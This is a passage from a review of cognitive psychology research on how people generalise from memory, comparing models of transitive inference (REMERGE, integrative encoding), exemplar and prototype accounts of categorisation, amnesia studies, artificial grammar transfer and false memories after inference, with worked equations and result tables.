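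The overnight improvement in Ellenbogen and colleagues' study can be explained similarly, without a ranking forming during the interval. In REMERGE, raising the weights from 1.29 to 1.35 lifts inference well above chance while barely changing memory for the taught pairs. Kumaran and McClelland themselves saw two weaknesses in this explanation. Sleep helped people most on pairs that were further apart in the ranking, which the model does not reproduce, and sleep usually slows forgetting instead of making memories stronger than they were just after learning. A new representation formed offline therefore remains a reasonable explanation.

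### Rankings and longer chains

In transitive inference, the model also has to represent which item wins. Each pair unit excites the response for its winner and inhibits the response for its loser. Suppose the model has learned A over B, B over C, and so on to E over F, and now has to choose between B and D. The loop activates the B–C and C–D units more than the others, because both send activity to C. B–C excites the response for B and C–D inhibits the response for D, so the model chooses B without any stored ranking.

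Kumaran and McClelland used this to predict the effect of a later change. If the person now learns that F beats A, the ranking becomes a circle. B still beats E by way of C and D, but E now also beats B by way of F and A. These two routes are equally long, and in the simulation the model no longer prefers either item. It still prefers B to D, because the route from B to D through C is shorter than the route back from D to B. Someone who had already stored the six items in order should keep choosing B over E, since learning about F and A would not normally change the positions of B and E.

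Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, point out another consequence of the loop. Activity fades as it passes through more units, so choosing between items far apart in a ranking should be harder for REMERGE than choosing between closer ones.

Activity might also spread between memories in a simpler way. In *Inference within episodic memory reflects pattern completion* (Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues, 2020), people learned 60 made-up events, one pair of elements at a time. Half of the events were chains, for example an object with a place, the place with a person, and the person with an animal. Within a chain, remembering one taught pair did not make people more likely than expected to remember another, as if they had stored each pair separately. But their success in linking the object to the person depended on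 memory for the object–place and place–person pairs, and was unrelated to memory for the person–animal pair.

Ikhsan and colleagues reproduced these results with a simple network in which activity spreads from each element to its learned partners. Integrative encoding would produce the same dependence, since it also needs both linking pairs. The independence of the taught pairs is harder to explain by a single joined memory, which ought to make people remember or forget the pairs together.

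### When a computed answer becomes a memory

If someone works out at test that coffee goes with cherries and remembers the answer, a second test measures memory for the first.

Suppose that a REMERGE network gains an A–C unit after the first test, with the same weights as its other units. On the next A–C trial, this unit matches two objects on the screen and reaches 0.73 on the first pass, compared with 0.09 for each of A–B, B–C and Y–Z. The network therefore handles the untaught question as it would a taught one. An experimenter who saw only the fast, accurate answer on the second test might conclude that the link had formed during study.

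The original model cannot learn this way because Kumaran and McClelland fixed its weights during each test. But they found it "very appealing" that computed generalisations might then enter memory. Such a memory would have its own unit, so it could exist alongside A–B and B–C without damaging them. Kumaran and McClelland also warned that it is risky to let a network learn from its own recall. If everything a network retrieved became a new memory, its mistakes would presumably be stored too.

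Jensen and colleagues built a version of REMERGE that learns. It adds a unit for each pair the first time that pair appears, and learns from feedback which of the two items to favour. After training on a five-item ranking, it has four pair units, one for each pair of neighbours. By the end of a test that includes every possible pair, it has ten, and can use direct experience to answer questions that at first required inference. The first test trials are therefore especially important. In data from a monkey named Hubble, Jensen and colleagues estimated accuracy at "trial zero", before he had seen any untaught pair, and again after 210 test trials, when every pair was familiar.

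Even a first test may come too late to show when the link was made. Participants who know that A–C questions are coming, as in Banino and colleagues' first experiment, can work out the answers while they study or in the pause before the test, in effect asking themselves the questions before the experimenter does.

The same loop could produce all of these outcomes. When someone studies B–C, B activates the A–B unit, which activates A, providing the reminder that integrative encoding requires. If the learner stores the resulting pattern, the link exists before any test. The loop can also join memories during rest. Kumaran and McClelland simulated this by giving the network a maze like Gupta and colleagues' and activating one location at random, with no task. About 14% of the sequences the network produced were shortcuts that no rat had taken, a higher proportion than Gupta and colleagues had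 recorded. If the loop runs at test and the person stores the result, they can later recall the answer from memory.

The brain may alternate between learning and retrieval even when an experiment separates them. Hasselmo and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus switches between the two in time with the theta rhythm, a wave of activity that repeats three to eight times a second. In one part of each cycle, input from the entorhinal cortex dominates and supports learning. In another, input from CA3 dominates and supports retrieval. On this view, a participant who looks at a single pair for a few seconds goes through many rounds of both.

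We can still ask when a link formed, but only about a particular link and a particular test. A person could link some pairs during study, work out others at the first test, and remember all of them at the second.

### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about memory for the original pairs. Banino and colleagues reasoned that if people blend the pairs while learning, the best generalisers should be worst at remembering which objects they saw together, whereas if people combine separate memories at test, the best generalisers should remember the pairs best. The first prediction assumes that the blended memory replaces the pairs. Banino and colleagues also modelled a learner who adds an A–B–C memory while keeping A–B and B–C, and this learner need not lose any memory for the pairs. They noted that this arrangement differs from what supporters of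 integration at encoding have usually proposed and resembles a version of REMERGE that stores its answers.

Researchers who believe that people can link memories during study still make conflicting predictions about training order. In the C-HORSE model, the overlapping codes of the shorter route need interleaved training, because a long run of one pair disrupts the other. Berens and Bird expected the opposite. They thought interleaving would draw attention to the differences between pairs, keep the memories separate and leave people to make inferences at test, whereas teaching the pairs in an ordered sequence of blocks would help people link them as they learned.

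Integrative encoding alone does not predict which learning schedule should lead to integration. Participants in *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* learned half of the overlapping pairs in blocks and half in alternation. After a block of 12 presentations, A–B is well established, which might make it easier for B to reactivate A. Under alternation, A–B is weaker but more recent, and pattern completion also tends to favour recent memories. So there was reason to expect integration under either schedule.

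Kumaran and McClelland derived the effect of changing a premise for REMERGE and the temporal context model. For the other accounts, the predictions below follow from how each mechanism works. They assume that the participant has not already practised the untaught question. Later experiments on memory errors, response speed, altered premises and brain activity test several of them.

| Account | Speed of the untaught answer | Memory for the original pairs | Training order | Later change to a premise |
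|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative encoding | About as fast as a taught pair | Worse in people who generalise well if the joined memory replaces the pairs; unharmed if it is stored beside them | One exposure can be enough; blocks work if B still brings A back | The old A–C answer persists unless the change also revises the joined memory |
| Slow overlap (C-HORSE's shorter route) | About as fast as a taught pair once the overlap has formed | Shared features survive better than detail, unless the longer route also stored the pairs | Needs repeated, interleaved exposure; long blocks disrupt it | The A–C answer shifts gradually with further training |
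| Offline replay | Slow before rest or sleep, fast afterwards | Unharmed if replay adds a joined memory and leaves the pairs intact | Time for rest matters more than order | A change before the rest can alter the link; the link outlasts a later one |
| On-demand integration (REMERGE) | Slower than a taught pair, and harder across longer chains | Better in people who generalise well | Any order that leaves both pairs strong; interleaving may favour it by keeping them separate | The answer changes as soon as the person learns the new premise |

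## Could memories of individual examples produce the same answers?

In REMERGE, someone can connect coffee with cherries without a memory that links them. Similarly, in category learning, a person could sort a new animal correctly by comparing it with animals they remember, without having worked out what a typical member of the category looks like.

Early experiments seemed to rule out an account based on memories of individual examples. In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele made patterns of dots, then distorted them by moving the dots at random. Participants learned to sort the distortions into categories without seeing the original patterns, called prototypes. They still classified the prototypes almost as well as the distortions they had studied, and better than new distortions. In 1970 Posner and Keele reported that people also forgot the prototypes more slowly than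 the patterns they had seen. The obvious explanation was that people had averaged the studied patterns while learning and stored the result.

### Averaging at the moment of the question

In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the context model, in which the learner stores each example with its category and nothing else. To classify a new case, the learner compares it with every stored example. A matching feature leaves the similarity unchanged, and each mismatch multiplies it by a number s between 0 and 1. If s is the same for every feature, then

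similarity of x and y = s^(number of mismatching features)

Because the model multiplies similarities across features, one close match counts for more than several partial ones. With s at 0.3, an example that differs in one feature has a similarity of 0.3, and one that differs in three has a similarity of 0.027.

Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model (1986) extended this to features that vary continuously, such as size, and to learners who attend to some features more than others. Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, use a standard version for features with two values:

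similarity of x and y = exp(−c × Σ w × |x − y|)

The sum runs over the features, and w is the attention each one receives. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast similarity falls as two items become more different. With four equally weighted features and c at 4.8, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, as in the context model. To get the evidence for category A, S(A), the model adds up the similarities to all the examples in A. It then applies a choice rule:

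probability of choosing A = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

The prototype model uses the same equations, except that S(A) is the similarity to a single item, the prototype of A.

Suppose that animals have four features, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, and category B contains 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The prototypes, 1111 and 0000, do not appear in training. With s at 0.3, the exemplar model gives these results:

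| Animal | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 (never seen) | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.027 = 0.108 | 0.92 |
| 1110 (studied) | 1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27 | 0.0081 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.278 | 0.82 |

The model classifies the unseen prototype better than an animal it has stored, although it stores no average. The stored animal matches itself perfectly, but it is as similar to three members of B as to the other three members of A. The prototype is close to every member of A and far from every member of B.

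The model can also reproduce the slower forgetting of prototypes. If memories become harder to tell apart over time, so that s rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of classifying 1111 correctly falls from 0.99 to 0.92. For 1110 it falls twice as far, from 0.97 to 0.82. The difference depends on how good memory was to begin with. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.7, both probabilities fall by roughly a quarter.

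Hintzman's MINERVA 2 can even return a prototype that it has not stored. Its features have the value +1 or −1, or 0 if they are missing, and its response, the "echo", comes from three steps:

similarity = Σ (cue feature × trace feature) / number of features present in the cue or the trace

activation = similarity³

echo = Σ (activation × trace)

Suppose the cue is the name of category A, which has nothing in common with the name of B. The four A traces all become active to the same degree, a. On each feature, three of them have +1 and one has −1, so the echo is 2a on every feature, which is the pattern 1111. When Hintzman simulated forgetting by erasing features at random, the prototype survived better than the studied patterns there too.

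Posner and Keele's findings therefore do not show that people stored a prototype, though they are still compatible with it.

### Categorising without remembering

If people classify new cases by comparing them with remembered examples, losing those memories should impair classification. Yet amnesia seemed to leave this ability intact.

Knowlton and Squire (1993) showed patients with amnesia and healthy controls 40 strong distortions of one dot pattern, asking them only to point to the centre dot. They then said that the patterns all belonged to one category, and asked which of 84 new ones belonged too. Half of these were the prototype or distortions of it, and half were random. In a separate recognition task, participants saw five random patterns eight times each and later had to pick them out from five new ones. The patients were significantly worse than controls at recognition but did not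 differ significantly from them at categorisation, where the patients scored 59.9%. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn categories through a memory system that amnesia spares.

This argument assumes that two tasks relying on the same memories would be equally impaired. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky objected that critics of exemplar models had almost never specified how people use remembered examples to decide whether they have seen an item before. He proposed that people add up the item's similarity to all the examples, whatever their category. Categorisation depends on how similar the item is to the examples in one category compared with those in the other.

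Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, applied this idea to amnesia. They assumed that patients store examples as other people do but discriminate less well between them, which in the model means a lower sensitivity. The effect is easy to see in the four-feature example, if s rises from 0.3 to 0.6:

| | Good discrimination (s = 0.3) | Poor discrimination (s = 0.6) |
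|---|---|---|
| Probability of classing 1111 as A | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Probability of classing 1110 as A | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Total similarity of 1110 (studied) to all examples | 1.55 | 3.29 |
| Total similarity of 1111 (never seen) to all examples | 1.31 | 3.26 |

With good discrimination, the studied animal is 18% more familiar than the unseen one. With poor discrimination, the difference is less than 1%, so recognition is close to chance, while classification is still well above it. The same set of memories can therefore support classification but largely fail to support recognition.

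Nosofsky and Zaki also weakened healthy people's memories by delaying the test. After a week, students categorised 57% of the patterns correctly, and their results closely matched the patients'. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* reports the same dissociation in healthy people whose study time was limited, and in a model based on MINERVA 2 when the quality of its stored traces was lowered.

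The exemplar account predicts that amnesic patients should be somewhat worse at categorising, and Safa Zaki's 2004 meta-analysis concluded that their performance was not fully intact. Patients should also do worse when a category is harder to learn from vague memories. *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* reports such a case, in which amnesic patients learned to categorise dot patterns normally but were severely impaired with paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. Healthy people recognised the individual paintings very accurately and the dot patterns only moderately well, so they may have relied more on specific memories for the paintings. The result would also fit a two-system account if the spared system can handle dot patterns but not artistic style.

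Patient E.P. was harder for the exemplar model to explain. Squire and Knowlton (1995) found that he recognised studied patterns no better than chance, yet his categorisation was 61.1% correct. If his memory could not discriminate between patterns at all, the model would predict chance on both tasks.

Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, suspected that people could pass the categorisation test with no memory of the training. Half the test patterns resembled one another and the rest resembled nothing in particular, so someone could discover the category while taking the test. Flanery tried this herself on ten new sets of patterns, without studying any examples, and got 81.3% right. Unlike E.P., she knew how the test worked.

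The researchers told students who had seen no dot patterns that some had flashed on the screen too quickly to see during an earlier word task. These students were at chance on recognition but categorised 60.4% of the patterns correctly, almost the same as the patients. They accepted 70.9% of the prototypes, 61.3% of the slight distortions, 51.4% of the strong distortions and 36.6% of the random patterns. Palmeri and Flanery then repeated the experiment with new patterns for each of 88 students and found no significant difference in categorisation between those who had studied examples and those who had not.

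Knowlton and Squire had run a similar check, and their untrained participants performed at chance. But they had only asked these participants to imagine having seen some patterns. The participants may therefore have doubted that the task was possible, and they tended to reject everything. Palmeri and Flanery suggested a better test, in which the patterns outside the category are distortions of a second prototype. An untrained person might then notice two clusters but could not tell which was the target category.

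Students can learn during the test, but this does not prove that E.P. did. Bozoki, Grossman and Smith (2006) used artificial animals to compare categorisation with and without training in people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The patients learned more from training than they could pick up at test, and the training helped them about as much as it helped healthy controls. This counts against learning during the test as a complete explanation, at least for materials that are easy to describe. It does not rule out weak memories of the training examples, and it comes from a different group of patients. The exemplar model can explain how people categorise without training only if it has some way of storing test items as examples.

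### New letters, old grammar

Memory for individual examples has more trouble explaining how people apply what they have learned to material that looks nothing like those examples. Experiments on artificial grammar learning seemed to show that people can do this. Participants memorise strings of letters, such as MSSVS and MVRXV, generated by a hidden set of rules. They are then told that there were rules and asked to judge which new strings follow them. People typically do better than chance but cannot say much about the rules. They still beat chance, though by less, when the experimenter replaces all the letters, so that a string such as MSSVS might become JDDBD. Arthur Reber and others took this as evidence that people had learned an abstract structure, independent of any particular letters.

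Redington and Chater (1996) raised two objections in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*. One was that many of these experiments had no untrained control group. The effects were small, typically 55 to 60% correct where guessing gives 50%, and some people who had never seen a training string scored 56 or 57%. These untrained people could have picked up the most common patterns during the test, much like Palmeri and Flanery's students. The better-controlled experiments still found transfer. In one by St. John and Shanks, trained participants scored 59% with new letters and untrained participants scored 51%.

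The other objection was about what real transfer shows. Redington and Chater wrote simple programs that store only fragments of the training strings, such as all the pairs or triples of adjacent letters. Given a string in new letters, a program tries to translate it by consistently replacing each new letter with an old one, so that the result contains only stored fragments. Suppose it has stored only the pairs VX and XV. It accepts BFBF, because B could stand for V and F for X. It rejects BFFB, because every translation contains a doubled letter. The program stores only fragments in the old letters and works out the abstract pattern while judging the string.

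The table shows the proportion correct with new letters or symbols, for people and for programs that knew every fragment of the given kind.

| Experiment | People | Letter pairs | Letter triples | Triples, with starts and ends marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| St. John and Shanks | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Altmann and colleagues, Experiments 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
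| Altmann and colleagues, Experiment 4 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Pairs of symbols are almost useless, because too many translations fit. Triples are usually enough to match or beat people. In the last experiment people did better than any of the programs, but the programs were at a disadvantage because they looked for a new translation for every string, while the participants could use one throughout. A program that worked out that translation early could approach its score with the original symbols, which was 0.83 for triples.

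Redington and Chater wanted to show that transfer to new letters does not require abstract knowledge acquired during learning. They did not claim that people use these procedures. Similarly, *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Tunney and Altmann, 1999) replicated one transfer effect and found that people used a single cue to reject some of the ungrammatical sequences.

The fragments are a problem for exemplar models as well. Brooks and Vokey found that people were more likely to accept test strings that closely resembled a remembered string, and argued that people compare each test string with whole remembered strings. Knowlton and Squire (1994) found that this effect disappeared when they made the fragments equally common in similar and dissimilar strings, although they did not test it with new letters. Knowing which fragments recur is a modest form of generalised representation,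 since it reflects something many strings share, but it is much less general than a grammar and stays tied to the letters in which the person learned it.

### Evidence for prototypes

Exemplar models can produce a prototype effect, but it may not be the right size. In the four-feature example, the exemplar model gave the prototype 0.92 and a studied animal 0.82. With s set to about 0.55, the prototype model also gives the prototype 0.92, but it gives the studied animal only 0.77. Performance falls off more steeply with distance from the central point when items are compared with that point alone than when they are compared with the examples scattered around it.

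In *Journey to the Center of the Category*, David Smith and John Paul Minda used this difference to reanalyse the amnesia experiments. They found that participants often showed the steep pattern and that prototype models fitted the data well, while exemplar models fitted poorly. According to Zaki (2007), the exemplar model consistently underestimated how often people accepted the prototype and slight distortions of it. Nosofsky and Zaki had themselves acknowledged a similar misfit in 1998.

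The exemplar model can be defended in at least two ways. First, people may learn during the test, which in these experiments repeated the prototype and included many patterns close to it. Palmeri and Flanery's students had no training, yet they produced a gradient of 34 percentage points from prototypes to random patterns. Second, the model can be made more flexible. Some versions raise S(A) and S(B) to a power before comparing them, which makes choices more decisive. With s at 0.8 and a power of 5.4, the exemplar model gives 0.92 for the prototype and 0.77 for the studied animal, the same as the prototype model. These settings describe someone who barely distinguishes the remembered animals but responds very consistently to slight differences in overall similarity. The scores cannot rule out this combination, though it may seem odd.

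Houser and colleagues compared the models person by person, since averaging across a group can hide different strategies. Their participants tried to memorise the background scene paired with each of eight cartoon animals. Nobody told them that one category always appeared with forests and the other with mountains. In a surprise test, they guessed the habitat of 60% of the new animals correctly. They did about 12 points better on the unseen prototypes than on the studied animals.

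The researchers fitted both models to each participant's answers and checked the fits against 10,000 random shufflings of those answers. The prototype model fitted better for 41 of the 71 participants (58%) and the exemplar model for 14 (20%). Both models fitted one person about equally well, and the other 15 seemed to be guessing. The researchers had expected memorising individual animals to favour the exemplar model. An earlier study using the same stimuli with ordinary category training had found 73% prototype and 10% exemplar, so memorising may have shifted some people towards exemplars. In a second experiment, which compared the two kinds of training directly, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

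These figures are good evidence that most people's answers centred on the prototype, but weaker evidence that people had stored one. The fitted exemplar model had no power parameter, and a more flexible version might have fitted some of the prototype group better. The criterion for labelling people was also loose, because it accepted a difference in fit if chance would produce one that large less than 25% of the time. And people classified studied animals better than new ones equally far from the prototype, which a pure prototype model with equal attention to all features cannot explain.

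An even simpler strategy can look like prototype use. Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, describe a learner who remembers only the previous trial. If the new item resembles the previous one, the learner puts it in the same category, and if not, in the other category. Suppose 1111 appears during training in the four-feature example, straight after one of the eight other animals. The learner always classifies 1111 correctly, because it differs from every member of A in one feature and from every member of B in three. For 1110, six of the eight possible previous animals differ from it in exactly two features, so the learner usually has to guess and averages 62.5% correct.

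Palmeri and Mack report simulations of this strategy on 14 category problems from earlier research. On every problem where it did better than chance, Smith and Minda had reported evidence for prototypes in people. A prototype model also fitted the simulated answers to these problems better than an exemplar model did, although the simulated learner had neither a prototype nor any lasting memory of the examples. The strategy needs feedback on the previous trial, so it cannot fully explain results from tests without feedback.

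### Rules

People sometimes transfer what they have learned to cases that resemble neither a prototype nor any example. In a study by Casale and colleagues, participants did this with lines outside the training range when the rule was easy to put into words, but struggled when it was not. COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), a theory by Ashby and colleagues, predicts this difference. According to Taylor and colleagues, the implicit system learns which response goes with which region of perceptual space, whereas the verbal system holds a rule, such as "short lines go left", that applies to any line whatever its other properties.

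An exemplar model can reproduce part of this difference, depending on where the new lines fall. Suppose category A contains two lines with (length, steepness) values of (1, 2) and (2, 3), and category B contains (2, 1) and (3, 2). A line belongs in A if its steepness value is greater than its length value, which is not an easy rule to describe. A new line at (0, 10) is at a distance of 9 from both A examples and 11 from both B examples, so the model puts it in A. A new line at (10, 12) also belongs in A, but it lies further along the boundary. Its distances from the two A examples are 19 and 17, the same as its distances from the two B examples, so the model favours neither category.

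If the categories differ only in length, moving a new line far along the boundary means changing its steepness. Once the line is steeper than every example, making it steeper still adds the same amount to its distance from each of them. Its similarities to the examples all shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the choice rule, so the model keeps choosing correctly. The model therefore transfers along a one-dimensional boundary but fails along a diagonal one, even though it has a single system and no category rule.

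This explanation works only if people can act on extremely small similarities. With a little random noise in memory, the model would perform at chance in both conditions, and people's success with the verbal rule would be hard to explain without a rule. A rule also makes that success less surprising, since people who can say "short lines go left" have no reason to stop applying it beyond the steepness they trained on. Transfer of this kind is better evidence for a rule than good performance on a prototype is for a stored average, but it does not show whether people formed the rule while learning or when the new lines appeared.

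### When each model does better

Some categories can't be told apart by their averages. Suppose category A contains 11 and 00, and category B contains 10 and 01. Both average to a half on each feature, so a model with one prototype per category performs at chance. An exemplar model with s at 0.1 classifies a studied item correctly 83% of the time. People can learn such categories, but they may use a rule, since the two features match in A and differ in B.

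Smith and Minda found in 1998 that prototype models fit people's responses best early in training and with large, coherent categories. Exemplar models caught up or moved ahead later, especially with small, poorly separated categories whose few members people saw repeatedly. This makes sense if people need repetition to learn individual items. The early advantage for prototype models may partly reflect strategies such as using only the previous trial.

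Most of this evidence comes from artificial stimuli with a few features. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* tested the models on people's judgements of photographs, using machine learning to describe the images. Simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, which had usually performed better in the laboratory.

In 2019, Homa and colleagues trained people on dot patterns that never repeated, which left little opportunity to memorise any of them. They argued that the results were a severe problem for exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022) responded in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat* with an account based on exemplars alone.

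The Varying Abstraction Model, which *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes as a middle ground between the prototype and exemplar models, merges some examples and keeps others separate. A learner might average 1110 and 1101 but remember 1011 and 0111 individually. There are 15 ways of grouping four examples, from four separate memories to one average, so a problem with two categories of four examples each has 225 possible versions of the model, with the exemplar and prototype models at the extremes. This is more realistic than assuming that every learner uses one extreme or the other, but with so many versions, several are likely to fit the same answers about equally well. Barsalou's point also applies, since a summary that records which features go together can imitate separate examples.

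People could also keep several kinds of memory at once. In *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning*, one route through the hippocampal network stores a separate trace of each example, much as the exemplar model does. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, found signs of both prototypes and exemplars in the brain during a single task. Houser and colleagues' participants may also have had both kinds of memory, since most of them classified by prototype after learning specific pairings of animals and scenes. If so, a person's answers show at most which memory they used on that test, and they might use the other when the question changes.

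## What do memory for the original episodes, and errors about them, reveal?

Someone who links coffee to cherries may also remember that the two never appeared together. This requires source memory, which is memory for the circumstances of learning. Several experiments have tested both kinds of performance, to see whether better inference goes with better or worse memory for the episodes behind it.

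Generalisation and memory for the original pairs should rise together if people combine separate memories at test, and trade off if a merged memory replaces the pairs. They can also rise together under integrative encoding that keeps the pairs, because a learner must remember coffee with the blanket well to link coffee to the cherries. A positive relation therefore counts against merging that replaces the pairs, but much less against integrative encoding in general.

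### Better source memory, better inference

In Banino and colleagues' study, accuracy scores fitted chaining and a joined memory equally well. After choosing an object on each test trial, participants also answered a source question about whether it had appeared side by side with the cue ("direct") or was connected to it only through a third object ("indirect"). The researchers analysed this answer only when the choice was right.

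In Experiment 1, 24 people studied 16 triplets at a time and saw each pair once, for two and a half seconds. In Experiment 2, 21 people tried to keep the pairs apart. Experiment 3 repeated the first with 16 people and showed a landscape before each B–C pair, with half of the landscapes familiar and half new. Earlier work suggested that familiar things put the hippocampus into a state that favours retrieval, so a familiar landscape might bring A to mind and encourage merging. Familiarity made no credible difference to inference or source memory, although Banino and colleagues advised caution about this null result.

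| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "direct" for A–B (correct) | 83% | 72% | 79% |
| Said "direct" for B–C (correct) | 57% | 50% | 59% |
| Said "direct" for A–C (wrong) | 31% | 46% | 31% |
| Odds of a correct inference, multiplied by, if A–B source answer is right | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Odds of a correct inference, multiplied by, if B–C source answer is right | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

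People in Experiment 1 had some memory of which objects had appeared together. They said "direct" for 57% of the B–C pairs, which they had seen, and for 31% of the A–C pairs, which they had not. The 57% on its own looks like a sign of merging, because it is barely above 50% even though people usually chose the right partner on B–C trials. But 50% is the right baseline only if people who are unsure say "direct" half the time. They may lean towards "indirect", so comparing B–C with A–C is fairer. In Experiment 2 the gap between B–C and A–C was only four points.

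The last two rows of the table are evidence against merging. When people correctly remembered that B and C had appeared together, they were more likely to get the inference for that triplet right, and the same was true of A and B. If merging had replaced memories of the separate pairs, inference should have been most accurate when source memory was worst.

However, such a correlation can arise without any causal connection. Banino and colleagues' analysis allowed for some people being better than others overall, but some triplets are also easier to remember than others. Suppose that half the triplets are vivid and half are dull. A person answers the source question correctly for 90% of vivid triplets and 60% of dull ones, and gets the inference right at the same rates. Within each kind, the two answers are independent. The inference will then be right for 78% of the triplets with a correct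 source answer and for 66% of the others. That is an odds ratio of 1.8, about the size Banino and colleagues found. Differences in vividness could also hide real harm from merging, if vivid triplets gained more from being vivid than they lost by being merged.

### Poor source memory without merging

Banino and colleagues also showed that poor source memory does not imply a merged memory. They simulated their results with REMERGE, in which separate pair memories activate one another in a loop at test. They added one assumption, that learning A–B interferes with learning B–C and leaves the B–C connections a little weaker. On the source question, the model tends to respond "indirect" if it has retrieved an object that is not on the screen.

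The blanket and the cherries did appear together, but the blanket also activates the stronger memory of coffee with the blanket. That memory activates coffee, which is not on the screen, so the model responds "indirect" to such pairs about half the time. When the question is about coffee and the blanket, their strong memory suppresses the weaker one, the cherries stay almost inactive, and the model usually responds "direct". For coffee and cherries, both pair memories activate the blanket, which is not on the screen, and the model responds "indirect" about 70% of the time. The model thus reproduces the poor B–C score even though it stores each pair separately.

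The researchers then compared REMERGE with three models that store a blended A–B–C memory. The table gives each model's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly the model fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. A model that guesses at random scores 664.

| Model | What it stores | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMERGE | A–B and a weaker B–C | 5 | 547 |
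| Blend 1 | A–B–C only | 4 | 582 |
| Blend 2 | A–B–C, A–B and B–C | 5 | 560 |
| Blend 3 | A–B–C, A–B and a weaker B–C | 6 | 555 |

The simplest blend did badly, which is good evidence that people had not just replaced the pairs with a single memory. Blend 3 is harder to rule out. By the usual conventions a difference of 8 in BIC is strong evidence, but about half of it comes from the penalty for Blend 3's extra parameter. The blended models also lacked REMERGE's loop, so the comparison changed both what the model stores and how it retrieves. None of the four models combined the loop with a stored A–B–C memory. Banino and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested every model with blended memories, and named the temporal context model as one they had left out.

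### Errors that appear only after the inference

Making an inference can change the memories it draws on, so the order of the memory and inference tests matters. Carpenter and Schacter made this order the focus of their experiments in *Flexible Retrieval* (2017).

Carpenter and Schacter showed participants scenes of everyday life for ten seconds each. In one, a person (A) was with a toy (B) in a room with a white couch. In a later one, a different person (C) was with the same toy in a room with a brown couch. The researchers told participants to learn both the scenes and the link between the two people. One or two days later, participants answered questions such as what colour the couch was in the scene with person A, choosing from white, brown or grey, and then said which set of pictures the detail came from. The researchers counted a false memory when someone chose brown, the detail from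 the other scene, and placed it in the scene with A or in both scenes.

Participants answered these questions before the inference test for half of the 24 triplets and after it for the other half. If people mix the two scenes while learning, they should have more false memories for the triplets they can solve than for those they can't, whether the questions came before or after the inference test. If they mix the scenes when they work out the answer, this difference should appear only when the questions came after the test. The analysis covered only triplets for which participants remembered the directly learned pairs, so a failed inference did not mean that they had forgotten the toy.

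| False memories | Correct inference, asked before | Correct inference, asked after | Failed inference, asked before | Failed inference, asked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 21% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Experiment 2 | 22% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Experiment 3 | 22% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Experiment 4 | 19% | 26% | 23% | 23% |

In every experiment, each with 24 people in this analysis, false memories rose by five to seven percentage points after a successful inference and did not rise after a failed one. With ten questions per triplet, that is a little more than one extra false memory for every two triplets solved. The second experiment let participants answer "neither" on the inference test, to reduce guessing. The third put half an hour of unrelated tasks between the inference test and the second set of questions. In the fourth, people answered only the A–C questions before the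 second set, so retrieving the original pairs could not have caused the errors.

The errors were specific to details from the other scene. People did not place more grey couches in the scenes, as they should have if they had only become more willing to name a source after the inference test. That willingness may have contributed, though, because in Experiment 1 people became less likely to answer "unsure" after a successful inference, and their correct memories also increased.

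Carpenter and Schacter found more false memories for the triplets people solved than for the others only when they asked about the scenes after the inference test. When they asked before the test, the triplets that people went on to solve had slightly fewer false memories in all four experiments. This counts against the idea that people merged the scenes while learning, which the later questions alone could have suggested. Differences in vividness cannot easily explain the pattern either, since a vivid triplet is vivid both before and after the test.

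But the design shows only when the scenes were mixed, and the link between the two people could have formed earlier. A participant might link person A to person C while studying the second scene and still remember which couch was where. Using that link at test could then bring both scenes to mind and mix them for the first time, and the results in the table would look the same. Carpenter and Schacter's second prediction assumes that integrative encoding blends the backgrounds along with the people, which it need not do. They were also cautious about the scope of their result because participants saw each scene once, and earlier research suggested that integrative encoding matters more when people see the pairs repeatedly.

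In Banino and colleagues' experiments, the A–C question always came before the questions about that triplet's pairs, so answering it might have damaged memory for B–C. They tested this in Experiment 4, in which 16 people had no A–C questions for half of the triplets, and found that the A–C questions did not explain why source memory was so much worse for B–C than for A–B. So testing seems to have caused the errors in one set of experiments but not the large gap between B–C and A–B in the other.

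### Look-alike faces and related objects

Results from acquired equivalence tasks are mixed. Shohamy and Wagner thought that good generalisers merge the faces and scenes as they learn, and reported informally that these people also confused learned pairings with inferred ones. Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* that this observation has been hard to replicate.

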